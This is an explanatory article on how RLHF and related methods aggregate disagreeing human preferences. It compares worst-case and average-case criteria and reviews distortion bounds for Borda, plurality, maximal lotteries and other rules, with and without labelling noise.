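# Worst-case and average-case criteria for judging preference aggregation in learning from human feedback

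## What do "worst case" and "average case" mean for an aggregation rule?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a standard way of fitting a language model to human preferences. People compare pairs of the model's outputs and mark the better one, and the developer then trains the model to produce more outputs like the ones they preferred. People disagree, so a developer who trains one model for everybody needs a procedure for settling the disagreements, called an aggregation rule. Elections need one too, and much of the theory comes from social choice theory, the mathematical study of ways to combine individual preferences into a collective decision. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) describes how the concepts of social choice theory apply to RLHF and where the two settings differ.

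Many criteria for comparing aggregation rules are called "worst case" or "average case", and each name has two meanings. A worst case can be the person whom the trained model serves worst, or the population on which a rule gives its worst result. A population here is the distribution of utilities among the people whose preferences the rule combines, and a utility is a number, usually from 0 to 1, for how good a response is for a person. A rule can do well in one of these senses and badly in the other.

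### From comparisons to a trained model

RLHF starts from a model that already writes fluent text. For each prompt, the model has a probability distribution over possible responses. Such a distribution is called a policy, and the starting model is the reference policy.

Labellers, the people who give the feedback, read a prompt with two responses and say which is better. Some developers collect rankings of several responses and split them into pairs, as Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describe in their survey of the field. The developer then fits a reward model, a function that gives every response a score, so that the scores predict the labellers' choices as well as possible. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model. For a single labeller with utilities u, it puts the probability of preferring response x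 to response y at

p(x ≻ y) = σ(β · (u(x) − u(y))), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

The logistic function σ turns a gap of zero into a probability of one half and a large gap into near certainty. The inverse temperature β determines how reliably answers follow utilities. If two responses differ by 0.5 in utility, the better one wins 62% of comparisons at β = 1, 92% at β = 5 and practically all of them at β = 20. For a feel of what is realistic, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, imagine a labeller who prefers the worst possible response to the best possible one 1% of the time, which corresponds to a β of ln 99, or about 4.6. (Notation varies: many papers write β for the strength of the penalty that comes next, and Halpern and colleagues write η for the inverse temperature.)

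In the last step the developer trains the policy to earn high scores from the reward model. Left alone, this would pull the model far from where it started, so the developer subtracts a penalty proportional to the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Theorists often replace the penalty with a cap, the KL limit. With a penalty of strength λ and scores r, the best policy has a closed form:

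π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/λ).

As λ shrinks towards zero, all the probability moves to the response with the highest score, and the reference policy stops affecting the result.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) fits the scores and trains the policy in one step. The developer inverts the closed form, treats λ · ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) as the score of y, and adjusts the policy until these implied scores fit the comparisons. Gölz and colleagues prove that DPO and RLHF produce the same policy when their penalties have the same strength, even if labellers disagree.

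### One reward model for people who disagree

The fitting step treats all comparisons as if they came from one person. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2026) points out that RLHF and DPO both often rest on the assumption that labellers have the same preferences.

Suppose three responses, P, Q and R, are worth 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 to 70% of people, and 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 to the other 30%. If each person chooses according to a Bradley-Terry model with β = 5, P beats Q in 59.5% of comparisons, Q beats R in 67.1%, and P beats R in 68.5%. No single Bradley-Terry model can produce these win rates, because score differences add up in such a model, and the first two rates would require P to beat R in 75% of comparisons. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove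 the general result that one Bradley-Terry model cannot represent a mixture of such models.

The fitted scores therefore can't match all three win rates exactly. If every pair comes up equally often, the best-fitting scores imply win rates of 57.1%, 64.7% and 70.9%, each off by 2.4 percentage points. But these errors cancel when we average each response's win rate over its two rivals. In both the data and the fitted model, P averages 64.0%, Q 53.8% and R 32.2%.

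This holds for any number of responses. Maximum likelihood, the usual fitting method, moves the score of each response y until the predicted and observed win rates against the other responses z have the same sum:

Σ σ(r(y) − r(z)) = Σ p(y ≻ z).

Adding one half to both sides, for a comparison of y with itself, makes the left side the same increasing function of r(y) for every response. Responses with higher scores therefore always have higher average win rates. A response's average win rate is its Borda score, and the Borda rule chooses the response with the highest one, so RLHF without a KL limit chooses the Borda winner. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved this for training data where the reward model's input omits something that affects the answers, such as the labeller's identity. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation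 itself to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on scoring tournaments. For DPO, Shirali and colleagues show that the ratio π(y)/π_ref(y) also ranks responses by Borda score.

The equivalence holds only with unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can score each response separately. It also depends on which pairs the developer chooses. In an example by Shirali and colleagues, one group values three responses at 6, 1 and 4, and an equally large group values them at 3, 9 and 4. The second response has the highest average utility, and DPO ranks it above the first when the third makes up 2% of the responses in the comparison data. When that share rises to 4%, DPO ranks the first above the second, although nobody's preferences have changed. More data would not help, because the Borda score averages over whichever rivals the developer samples. Halpern and colleagues note that many developers replace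 divided answers with the majority's answer before fitting, which turns the Borda rule into the Copeland rule, a count of majority contests won.

Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users can say whether they want information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Most users come from richer families and find the information a slight nuisance, but it matters a great deal to the poorer minority. Including it has a higher average utility but a lower Borda score, so RLHF trains the chatbot to leave it out.

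### Maximal lotteries and NLHF

Other aggregation rules can pick a different winner from the Borda rule given the same answers. Suppose that 60% of labellers rank three responses A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A, all without error. A beats B and C by 60 to 40 each, so it is the Condorcet winner, meaning the response that beats every other in majority comparisons. But B has the higher Borda score, 0.7 against 0.6, because it wins every comparison with C.

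Maximal lotteries choose A here. The margin of x over y is the share of labellers who prefer x minus the share who prefer y. A maximal lottery assigns probabilities to responses so that its average margin against any other assignment is at least zero. A Condorcet winner gets probability 1. If there is none, the probability is spread over several responses. For example, if three equal groups rank the responses A, B, C, then B, C, A, then C, A, B, each response beats one rival and loses to the other by the same margin, and the maximal lottery gives each a probability of one third.

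This is the equilibrium strategy of a two-player game in which each player submits a policy and the margin is the payoff. Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) applies this idea to language models. The developer trains the policy against its own successive versions, without a reward model, and penalizes both players for moving away from the reference policy. If there is no penalty and the set of responses is finite, the result is the maximal lottery for each prompt.

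The rankings in the 60–40 example don't determine whether A or B was the right choice. Suppose the majority values A, B and C at 1, 0.9 and 0, and the minority values them at 0, 1 and 0.5. B then has an average utility of 0.94, against 0.60 for A. Now change the majority's values to 1, 0.1 and 0, and the minority's to 0.9, 1 and 0.95. The rankings stay the same, but A now has the higher average utility, 0.96 against 0.46. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of average utilities from such comparisons, however many it has. A developer who knew the utilities could compute which response is best on average, but one who has only comparisons must choose a rule for the whole range of populations that might have produced them. The developer must also decide whether average utility is the right criterion.

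### The choice over people

In the earlier example with P, Q and R, average utility across the population, also known as utilitarian welfare, is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66 for P, 0.60 for Q and 0.41 for R, so this criterion selects P. The worst-off group gets 0.1 under P, 0.6 under Q and 0.2 under R, so a criterion that takes the worst case over people selects Q. On these utilities, the Borda rule and maximal lotteries both choose P, as average utility does.

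The average depends on group size, but the worst case over people does not. P has the higher average as long as the minority makes up less than 37.5% of the population, while Q has the better worst case whether the minority is 30% or 1%. This appeals to those who worry about small groups, but it leaves everyone else worse off. There are also intermediate criteria, such as Nash welfare, the product of people's utilities, which Halpern and colleagues mention. It ranks a response worth 2 to everyone above one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest, although the averages are equal.

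Some apparent defects of a rule are defects under only one of these criteria. Shirali and colleagues describe three equally large groups of readers. The first values short, medium and long summaries at 0, 1 and 4, the second at 4, 1 and 0, and the third at 0, 1 and 0. Short and long summaries have a higher average utility than medium ones, 1.33 against 1, but the medium summary narrowly wins on Borda score, with a win rate of 50.3% against each rival. They treat this as a fault, the promotion of mediocrity. Yet the medium summary is the only one worth more than 0 to every group, so it is the best choice if the criterion is the utility of the worst-off group.

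The worst case over people also depends more on the utility scale than the average does. A person's comparisons depend only on the differences between their own utilities, so adding 0.8 to each utility the 30% group assigns to P, Q and R changes none of its members' answers. All three averages rise by 0.24 and keep their order, but the lowest utility under P is now 0.9, and P replaces Q as the best response for the worst-off. Shirali and colleagues prove, under weak conditions, that only a weighted sum of people's utilities (plus a constant) gives the same ranking for every set of utilities consistent with the comparisons. They conclude that the average is the natural objective for a single policy, and that taking the minimum is not well defined. A fixed scale from 0 to 1 rules out the shift by 0.8, which makes the objection somewhat weaker, but anyone who uses such a scale has to defend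 the claim that one person's 0.6 means the same as another's.

### The choice over populations

A criterion must also be usable when the population is unknown. We can measure how well a rule does on one population by its welfare ratio. This is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the rule achieves, so a ratio of 1 is perfect.

Suppose there are ten possible populations. Rule 1 has a ratio of 1 in nine of them and 5 in the tenth, where people get a fifth of what they could have had. Rule 2 has a ratio of 1.5 in all ten. Rule 2 is better in the worst case over populations, where its ratio is 1.5 and rule 1's is 5. If the ten populations are equally likely, rule 1 is better on average, with a mean ratio of 1.4 compared with 1.5 for rule 2.

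The mean depends on the weights. If the tenth population has probability q, rule 1 averages 1 + 4q and beats rule 2 only while q is below 12.5%. The worst-case ranking is the same whether q is one in a million or one in ten, provided that the tenth population belongs to the allowed set. Means also depend on how the loss is expressed. If the ratios are inverted to measure the share of achievable utility, rule 1 averages 0.92 against 0.67 for rule 2 when q is 10%, and it stays ahead until q reaches about 42%. Inverting the ratios does not change the worst-case ranking.

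The worst case needs a set of allowed populations and the average case needs a probability distribution over them, but the comparisons supply neither. Both approaches have a history in voting theory. In *Optimal Social Choice Functions*, Boutilier, Caragiannis and colleagues (2012) studied rules for maximising expected welfare from rankings alone under three models, one of them worst-case. In *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, An and Du (2026) observe that guarantees in the classical theory are typically worst-case and ignore how real data are distributed. They think such analysis can be too pessimistic, because it excludes mechanisms that work well on realistic data, and too optimistic, because a mechanism can still fail badly when the data shift or people answer strategically.

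The most widely used worst-case measure is distortion, the largest welfare ratio that a rule has on any allowed population:

distortion(f) = max over populations D of [ max over x of W_D(x) / W_D(f) ],

where W_D(x) is the average utility of response x in population D and W_D(f) is the average utility of the output of rule f. Ge, Kehne and Vorobeychik, in *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice*, call it a worst-case approach, and over populations it is one. Within each population, though, W is an average over people. A rule with a distortion of 1 would still choose P in the example above and leave 30% of people with a utility of 0.1. Gölz and colleagues, who brought distortion to RLHF, are explicit that high average utility is necessary but not sufficient, and they leave the extension to fairness open.

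The two choices are independent, so there are four criteria. To illustrate them, we can add a second prompt on which everybody values P, Q and R at 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2. A population here is a distribution of utilities, so the same people can form a different population for each prompt. The divided population comes up one time in five and the united one four times in five. We compare a rule that chooses P on both prompts with a rule that chooses Q on both.

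| | Average over people | Worst case over people |
|---|---|---|
| **Worst case over populations** | Lowest average utility in any allowed population (distortion is the ratio version): P 0.66, Q 0.60 | Lowest utility of any group in any allowed population: P 0.10, Q 0.60 |
| **Average case over populations** | Expected average utility: P 0.85, Q 0.60 | Expected utility of the worst-off group: P 0.74, Q 0.60 |

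Q does better only where both choices are worst-case. If the divided population occurred half the time, Q would also do better in the lower right cell, by 0.60 to 0.50.

### Labelling noise is a separate matter

RLHF has other sources of randomness, which are distinct from averaging over people or populations. A labeller with fixed utilities may answer the same question differently on two occasions. The labellers and pairs are sampled at random. A policy that spreads its probability over several responses gives a user one of them at random.

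Gölz and colleagues define distortion for noisy answers by taking the expected utility over the possible answers and over the draw from the policy, letting the number of comparisons grow without limit, and only then finding the least favourable population. This worst case therefore excludes unlucky runs of answers. The population can have any utilities in the allowed range, but its members still answer according to the Bradley-Terry formula.

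The worst case over people depends on whether utility is assessed before or after an answer is drawn from the policy. A model that gives P half the time and R half the time gives the majority an expected utility of 0.55 and the minority 0.50, so by expected utility it looks nearly as good for the worst-off as a model that always gives Q. It does not look nearly as good when each answer is assessed separately, because every answer leaves one group with a utility of 0.2 or less.

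Noise and disagreement can look identical in the data. A win rate of 60% may come from a population in which everyone slightly prefers x and often errs, or from one in which 60% firmly prefer x, 40% firmly prefer y and nobody errs. Siththaranjan and colleagues treat both as cases of hidden context, information that affects the answers but does not reach the reward model. They also show that if the deviations from average utility are independent and follow the same distribution for every response, then under a mild further condition the fitted scores still rank responses by average utility. Random errors may well follow the same distribution for every response, but the deviations in the Pell Grant case do not, because opinion there divides much more sharply over one response than over the others.

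Unlimited data average out labellers' random mistakes, but β still affects every win rate, and so the information available to a rule. At moderate β, a strongly preferred response wins more often than a weakly preferred one, so the win rates partly reflect how much people care. This is why Gölz and colleagues can bound distortion in terms of β. As β grows without limit, this information disappears, because a labeller who values two responses at 0.51 and 0.50 then answers exactly like one who values them at 1 and 0.

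## Which rules pass a worst-case test when labellers answer without error?

The classical theory of distortion assumes that labellers never make mistakes, so their comparisons reveal only their rankings. Its results look bad for RLHF. The Borda rule has no finite worst-case guarantee, and neither does any rule that always selects the Condorcet winner when there is one. Plurality, which selects the response that most people rank first, does about as well as any deterministic rule can.

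### The definition and where it came from

A profile σ is a list of all labellers' rankings. Utilities u are consistent with σ if no labeller ranks a response above another that they value more. A rule f has only σ to work with, so its distortion on that profile is the largest welfare ratio over all the utilities that could lie behind the rankings:

dist(f, σ) = max over u consistent with σ of [ max over x of W_u(x) / W_u(f(σ)) ].

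The distortion of f is the largest value of dist(f, σ) over all profiles σ, but dist(f, σ) is also useful on its own for a single observed dataset. If f gives probabilities, W_u(f(σ)) is an expected value.

*Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, 2021) traces the measure to a 2006 paper by Procaccia and Rosenschein. Some early work was about software agents. *Voting Almost Maximizes Social Welfare Despite Limited Communication* (Caragiannis and Procaccia, 2010) uses the example of rovers on Mars that must agree on one of a million plans. Each rover can compute a utility for every plan, but sending all of them would take about 20 million bits, while naming a favourite takes 20. Distortion measures how much utility the rovers lose by voting. People are usually asked for rankings because, as Boutilier and colleagues point out, most people find it much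 easier to compare two things than to put numbers on them.

### Why the utilities need a common scale

Suppose half the labellers prefer x to y, the other half prefer y to x, and a rule selects x. If utilities can be any numbers from 0 to 1, the first half may value x at 0.001 and y at 0, while the second half values y at 1 and x at 0. On average y is then a thousand times better than x, and replacing 0.001 with ever smaller numbers makes the ratio grow without limit. The same argument applies with x and y swapped if the rule selects y, so no deterministic rule has finite distortion.

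Randomising doesn't help much. Boutilier and colleagues consider a profile in which each of the m responses is somebody's favourite. Any rule must give at least one of them a probability of 1/m or less, and the labeller who ranks that response first may be the only one who cares which response is chosen. The distortion therefore grows at least in proportion to m. According to Ge and colleagues, the best randomised rule for a large population ignores the rankings and picks a response uniformly at random.

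Theorists get finite bounds by normalising utilities. Most assume that each labeller's utilities are non-negative and add up to 1 (the unit-sum assumption). A common alternative, unit-range, sets each labeller's best response to 1 and worst to 0. Under unit-sum, the labellers who prefer x in the example must value it at 0.5 or more. The worst ratio is then 3, since y can average 0.75 while x averages 0.25.

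Gkatzelis, Latifian and Shah (2023), in *Best of Both Distortion Worlds*, give two reasons for normalising: it puts all labellers on the same scale, which seems fair, and finite bounds are impossible without it. Only the first is a reason to believe the results. The choice of scale also matters. In the Pell Grant example, with one response that includes the information and one that omits it, unit-sum allows the richer majority to have utilities of 0.49 and 0.51 while the poorer minority has 1 and 0. Unit-range forces the majority's utilities to 0 and 1, so the response the majority prefers is best by definition, and a majority vote can't pick the worse one.

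### A profile on which Borda and Condorcet rules fail

Suppose that three equally large groups rank four responses as follows.

| Group | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | c | b | d |
| 2 | b | c | d | a |
| 3 | d | c | a | b |

The Borda rule is equivalent to giving 3 points for a first place, 2 for a second, 1 for a third and none for a fourth. Counting one labeller per group, c gets 6 points, and a, b and d get 4 each. Two thirds of labellers prefer c in each of its pairwise comparisons, so c is also the Condorcet winner. RLHF without a KL limit and NLHF without a penalty would therefore both train the model to give c. The Copeland rule also selects c, as does the veto rule, which selects the response that the fewest people rank last.

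But nobody ranks c first. Each labeller may value their favourite at 0.99, c at 0.01 and the rest at 0. The averages are then 0.33 for a, b and d, and 0.01 for c, a ratio of 33. As the value of c shrinks towards zero, the ratio grows without limit. The same can happen on a unit-range scale, where a labeller may value their favourite at 1 and their second choice at almost 0. Every rule that selects c here has unbounded distortion. Anshelevich and colleagues credit the result for Borda to Procaccia and Rosenschein, and Gkatzelis and colleagues list Copeland as unbounded too.

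The same rankings fit a population in which everyone values their favourite and c at 0.5 each. There c averages 0.5 and the others 0.17, so c is clearly the right choice, but the worst-case criterion gives a rule no credit for it. (If the utilities are independent random draws from a uniform distribution, c has the highest expected value, and noisy answers would carry some information about which kind of population gave them.)

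On this profile, picking one of the four responses at random has a better worst-case guarantee than choosing any single response. Under unit-sum, the average utility of a can be as low as 1/12, when group 1 is indifferent between all four responses and nobody else values a at all. At the same time, the average for d can be as high as 19/36, with 1 from group 3, 1/3 from group 2 and 1/4 from group 1. The ratio is 19/3, or about 6.3, which is the worst case for a and, by symmetry, for b and d. The random rule always achieves an average of exactly 1/4, and no response can average more than 19/36, so its ratio is never above 19/9, or about 2.1.

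### Plurality and the best possible bounds

Error-free rankings guarantee very little about the utility of any response. Under unit-sum, a labeller who ranks a response first must value it at 1/m or more, but one who ranks it second may value it at 0. If a share q of labellers rank a response first, we can guarantee only that its average utility is at least q/m. Plurality picks the response with the largest q, which is at least 1/m, so the winner's average utility is at least 1/m². No response can average more than 1, so plurality has a distortion of at most m². Caragiannis and Procaccia gave this argument.

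No deterministic rule improves on this by more than a constant factor. Anshelevich and colleagues attribute the proof to a 2017 paper by Caragiannis, Nath, Procaccia and Shah, and sketch it with an example. For m = 10, eight responses are each the favourite of one eighth of the labellers, and the other two, y and z, are each the second choice of half of them. If a rule selects y or z, the average utility may be zero, because labellers may value only their favourites. If it selects x, the favourite of a group that ranks y second, members of that group may be indifferent between all ten responses, while everybody else values x at 0 and those who rank z second split their utility evenly between z and their favourite. Then x averages 0.0125 and z averages 0.26, a ratio of 21. The ratio in this construction grows with the square of m.

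Randomised rules can do much better because they can spread probability over several responses, but Boutilier and colleagues prove that their distortion is still at least of order √m. With 100 responses and ten equal groups, each with a different favourite, any rule must give at least one favourite a probability of 10% or less. The group that ranks it first may value nothing else, while everyone outside the group may be indifferent between all 100 responses. This favourite then has an average value of 0.109, and every other response has an average of 0.009. The rule's expected value is at most 0.019, so its distortion is at least 5.7.

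Their own rule comes close to that limit. Half the time it draws a response uniformly at random, and the other half it draws one with probability proportional to its score, where each labeller's kth choice earns 1/k points. A kth choice can be worth at most 1/k to a labeller, because k − 1 other responses are worth at least as much and the labeller's values total 1. Ebadian, Kahng and colleagues (2024), in *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting*, closed the remaining gap with a rule that achieves order √m under both unit-sum and unit-range. It randomly draws a committee of about √m responses, with the probabilities set so that no response is likely to have many labellers who prefer it to every committee member. Half the time it then picks a random committee member, and the other half it picks a random response from the full set.

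With probability 1/2, each of these rules picks uniformly at random from all m responses. This may be tolerable for a ballot with ten options. For a language model, m could be the number of all possible replies to a prompt, nearly all of them useless, so the developer would first have to make a shortlist.

### The objection that plurality should not win

Few social choice theorists would defend plurality, because it ignores everything below first place and lets similar responses split the vote. If 60% of labellers like a careful answer best but divide evenly among three wordings of it, while 40% favour the same careless answer, the careless answer wins by 40% to 20%. Alipour and Goyal (2026), in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, think that verdicts that favour plurality have limited the influence of distortion on the design of voting systems. Vote splitting would be worse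 with language models, since there are so many possible replies that almost every labeller could have a different favourite.

The objection is right about plurality, but it doesn't show that the calculation is wrong. A bound of m² is weak, since with ten responses it allows a rule to lose 99% of the achievable utility. Plurality's advantage also depends on the normalisation, under which only a labeller's first choice is guaranteed any utility. Without it, every deterministic rule, including plurality, has unbounded distortion. The classical bounds are better evidence that error-free rankings reveal little about utility than that plurality is a good rule.

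A second result by Caragiannis and Procaccia supports this reading. Suppose each rover votes for a plan at random, with a probability equal to its utility for that plan. Distortion then falls almost to 1 when voters far outnumber options, even though the rule is still plurality and the utilities can still be anything under unit-sum. It falls because the vote totals now reflect the strength of preferences. Human labellers who sometimes err also reveal something about how strong their preferences are, which is why Alipour and Goyal can reverse the classical ranking of these rules.

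Some theorists keep the assumption of error-free rankings but restrict the utilities labellers can have. Procaccia and Rosenschein considered the case where each labeller's utilities equal the Borda points, which makes the Borda rule optimal by construction. Researchers have given more attention to two weaker restrictions.

### Utilities as distances

Metric distortion places labellers and responses in a common space. Labellers rank nearer responses higher, and the aim is to choose the response with the smallest total distance from all labellers. The distances need no normalisation, but they must obey the triangle inequality, which means that going directly between two points is never longer than going through a third.

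This reduces c's distortion on the a, b, c, d profile from infinite to at most 2. Suppose a has the lowest total cost, and write A1, A2 and A3 for the distances of the three groups from a. Groups 2 and 3 prefer c to a, so their distances from c are at most A2 and A3. The distance between a and c is then at most 2·A2, going through group 2, and at most 2·A3, going through group 3, so it is at most the average of these limits, A2 + A3. Group 1 is therefore at most A1 + A2 + A3 from c. The three groups' costs for c sum to at most A1 + 2·A2 + 2·A3, which is no more than twice the total cost of a. The same argument applies if b or d has the lowest total cost.

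No deterministic rule can guarantee a distortion below 3. If half the labellers sit midway between x and y and rank x first, and the other half sit exactly at y, then the labellers' total distance to x is three times their total distance to y. With the positions reversed, the rankings are the same but y has three times the total distance of x, so a rule that sees only the rankings can do this badly whichever response it picks. Anshelevich, Bhardwaj and Postl (2015), in *Approximating Optimal Social Choice under Metric Preferences*, showed that Copeland has a distortion of 5 and that Borda and plurality both have a distortion of 2m − 1 for m responses, which is 19 for ten. They conjectured that some rule reaches 3. Anshelevich and colleagues report that Gkatzelis, Halpern and Shah found one in 2020.

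Plurality veto, a simpler rule by Kizilkaya and Kempe, also reaches 3. Each labeller puts a token on their favourite response. The labellers then take turns removing one token from the response they like least among those that still have tokens, and the last response with a token wins. With one labeller from each group in the a, b, c, d profile, c gets no token. The first labeller removes the token on d, the second removes the one on a, and b wins.

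| Rule | Distortion, unit-sum utilities | Distortion, metric costs |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | order m² | 2m − 1 |
| Borda | unbounded | 2m − 1 |
| Copeland | unbounded | 5 |
| Plurality veto | at least order n/m, for n labellers | 3 |
| Best deterministic rule | order m² | 3 |
| Best randomised rule | order √m | between 2.11 and 2.75 |

The last range comes from Ebadian and colleagues in January 2024. *Half Veto, Half Maximal Lottery, Five-halves Distortion* (2026) gives a bound of 2.5 in its title.

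A developer who relies on the metric column needs to be confident that preferences behave like distances. The triangle inequality excludes some ordinary disagreements. If two readers are both delighted with a plain answer, and one of them is equally delighted with a version that contains a joke, the other can't strongly dislike that version. Gkatzelis and colleagues warn that it can be hard to tell in advance whether the assumption holds. In case it doesn't, they offer a version of plurality veto that first drops responses that too few labellers rank first. Its distortion is of order m² under unit-sum and constant under metric costs, so up to a constant factor it is as good as any deterministic rule in both settings.

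The numbers are also smaller partly because they compare costs instead of utilities. If each group in the profile is at distance 0 from its favourite and distance 1 from everything else, the average cost is 1 for c and 2/3 for a, a ratio of only 1.5. Subtracting each cost from 1 turns it into a utility. The average utility is then 0 for c and 1/3 for a, so the ratio is infinite again, even though the preferences are the same. A bound of 3 on the cost ratio therefore doesn't guarantee people any share of the achievable utility. Ge and colleagues draw this distinction between minimising costs and maximising welfare when they explain why their approach is not a form of metric distortion.

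### Utilities as weighted features

Ge and colleagues keep utilities and restrict their form instead. They describe each response by d non-negative numbers that sum to 1, one for each feature, such as brevity or warmth. Each labeller has d non-negative weights that also sum to 1, and values a response at

u(response) = weight 1 × feature 1 + … + weight d × feature d.

The analysis also assumes that every labeller's weights are a mixture of the feature lists of available responses, which ensures that a labeller's favourite response is worth at least 1/d to them. This setup is useful for RLHF because the bounds can depend on the number of features, d, instead of the far larger number of possible responses, m.

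The linear model also handles duplicates better than unit-sum does. Under unit-sum, suppose half the labellers value only x and half value only y, so that both average 0.5. If an exact copy of x is added, those who like x must split their utility between the two copies, and x falls to an average of 0.25 while y stays at 0.5, although nobody feels any differently about either. In the linear model, the copy has the same features as x and so the same utility for everyone, and adding it changes no other utilities.

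The distortion of plurality is of order d times m or the number of labellers, whichever is smaller, so it still worsens as responses are added. The distortion of the rule based on 1/k points has no bound in terms of d, because copies of bad responses can draw probability towards them. Ge and colleagues propose a modified plurality rule that selects the response with the most of each feature, then holds a plurality vote among these finalists. Every labeller gives some feature a weight of at least 1/d, and the finalist for that feature has at least 1/d of it, so each labeller values some finalist at 1/d² or more. The winner is the favourite finalist of at least 1/d of the labellers, which gives a distortion of at most d³.

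No deterministic rule can have a worst-case bound below order d², but a randomised rule can achieve order √d. Both the d³ rule and the √d rule require the features of each response. If only the rankings are available, the best known randomised rule has a bound of order d, and it is not known whether any deterministic rule has a bound that depends only on d. These guarantees are also weak in absolute terms, since with d = 100 features, d² is 10,000.

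The linear form can't represent a labeller whose opinion of one feature depends on another, such as one who likes jokes in short answers and hates them in long ones. Because weights can't be negative, it also can't represent a labeller who dislikes a feature, unless the feature's absence counts as a separate feature.

Assuming linear utilities does not exclude the case in which Borda fails. If each of a, b, c and d has a single feature that no other response has, and each labeller puts all their weight on their favourite's feature, then every condition of the linear model holds with four features, and c again has an average utility of zero. Both Borda and Copeland therefore have unbounded distortion under linear utilities. Under distances, Copeland's distortion is bounded, but the guarantee for Borda, and so for RLHF without a KL limit, still gets worse with each response the developer adds.

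## How do noisy answers change the worst-case verdict?

The rules that failed in the error-free setting no longer fail when answers are noisy. In the earlier profile of a, b, c and d, three equal groups favour a, b and d respectively, and all rank c second. Suppose each labeller values their favourite at 1, c at just above 0, and the other two responses at 0. If nobody errs, Borda and Condorcet rules choose c.

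If the same people instead answer according to a Bradley-Terry model with β = 4.6, the group that loves a still picks it over c 99% of the time. The other two groups always picked c before, but now they split almost evenly because they hardly care which of the two they get. Overall, c wins about 34% of its comparisons with a and, by symmetry, the same share against b and d. Since c has the lowest Borda score and loses to every other response, none of Borda, Copeland or maximal lotteries selects it.

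In the other population that fits these rankings, everybody values both c and their favourite at 0.5. Here c is the right choice, and it wins 77% of its comparisons at β = 4.6. Error-free labellers would give identical answers in the two populations, but noisy labellers give different ones because people make more mistakes when they care less. The win rates therefore carry information about how much people care.

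### What the rule gets to see

Gölz and colleagues work out how much this information is worth in the worst case. They allow any utilities between 0 and 1, so they need neither the unit-sum nor the unit-range assumption. Each labeller is a fresh random draw from the population and compares one or more pairs of responses. The developer draws both members of a pair independently from a fixed distribution that gives every response some chance of appearing. All labellers share the same β, and one labeller's answers may depend on each other in any way. There is no KL limit, so RLHF amounts to the Borda rule and NLHF to maximal lotteries. (A KL limit changes the results for RLHF a good deal.)

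If every labeller answered thousands of questions, the developer could estimate each person's utilities, up to an added constant, and pick the best response. The problem is harder in the usual case, where many anonymous people each give a few answers. A rule can then use little besides the win rates, which are averages of σ(β · (u(x) − u(y))) over the population.

If σ were a straight line, the win rate of x over y would exceed one half by an amount proportional to the difference in average utility, and the response with the highest average utility would beat all the others. This was true of the Mars rovers that voted with probabilities equal to their utilities. But σ flattens out for large differences in utility, so a strong preference moves the win rate less than proportionally.

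### A guarantee for maximal lotteries

The proof bounds the curve σ(βt) from above with two straight lines. For a single labeller, let t = u(x) − u(y), which lies between −1 and 1. When t is positive, σ(βt) is concave and stays below its tangent at zero, which has slope β/4. When t is negative, σ(βt) is convex and stays below the chord joining its values at t = −1 and t = 0, which has slope s = σ(β) − ½. At β = 4.6, the tangent has slope 1.15 and the chord has slope 0.49.

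So σ(βt) − ½ is at most (β/4) · t when t is positive and at most s · t when t is negative. The chord is never steeper than the tangent, and utilities are never negative, so one inequality covers both cases:

σ(β · (u(x) − u(y))) − ½ ≤ (β/4) · u(x) − s · u(y).

Averaging over the population turns the left side into a win rate and the right side into average utilities:

p(x ≻ y) − ½ ≤ (β/4) · W(x) − s · W(y).

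This is the linearisation lemma of Gölz and colleagues. Swapping x and y gives the matching lower bound, p(x ≻ y) − ½ ≥ s · W(x) − (β/4) · W(y).

The guarantee for maximal lotteries now takes two lines. By definition, a maximal lottery wins on average at least half its comparisons with any response, including the response x* that has the highest average utility. Applying the lemma to those comparisons gives

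0 ≤ (β/4) · W(lottery) − s · W(x*),

and therefore

W(x*) / W(lottery) ≤ (β/4) / s = (β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)).

The right side, F, is about 1.08 at β = 1, 2.35 at β = 4.6 and 5.0 at β = 10, and is almost exactly β/2 for larger β. It does not depend on m, the number of responses. With error-free answers, by contrast, maximal lotteries have unbounded distortion, and even under unit-sum the best randomised rule's distortion grows with √m.

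At β = 4.6, the ratio is 2.35, so people always get at least 43% of the average utility that the best response would give them. Gölz and colleagues consider this quite reasonable for a worst case.

### A population that defeats every rule

No rule can improve on F if each labeller answers only one question. To prove this, Gölz and colleagues construct a population whose answers hide the best response completely. A small minority values one special response, a, at 1 and all the others at 0. The majority values a at 0 and each of the others at a small number ε. Everyone is indifferent among the others, so those win rates are all one half. The win rate of a against any of them is also one half if the minority, a share q of the population, has exactly the right size:

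q · (σ(β) − ½) = (1 − q) · (σ(βε) − ½).

With ε = 0.01 and β = 4.6, the minority has to be about 2.3% of the population. The average utility is then 0.0229 for a and 0.0098 for each of the others, a ratio of 2.35. A member of the minority cares 100 times as much about the choice as a member of the majority, but shifts the win rate only 43 times as much. Dividing 100 by 43 gives the same ratio, up to rounding.

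Since every win rate is one half, the data are coin flips and would look the same whichever response were the special one. Any rule must give at least one of the m responses a probability of 1/m or less, and that response may be a. The ratio is then at least 2.07 with ten responses and 2.32 with a hundred. It approaches F as m grows and ε shrinks.

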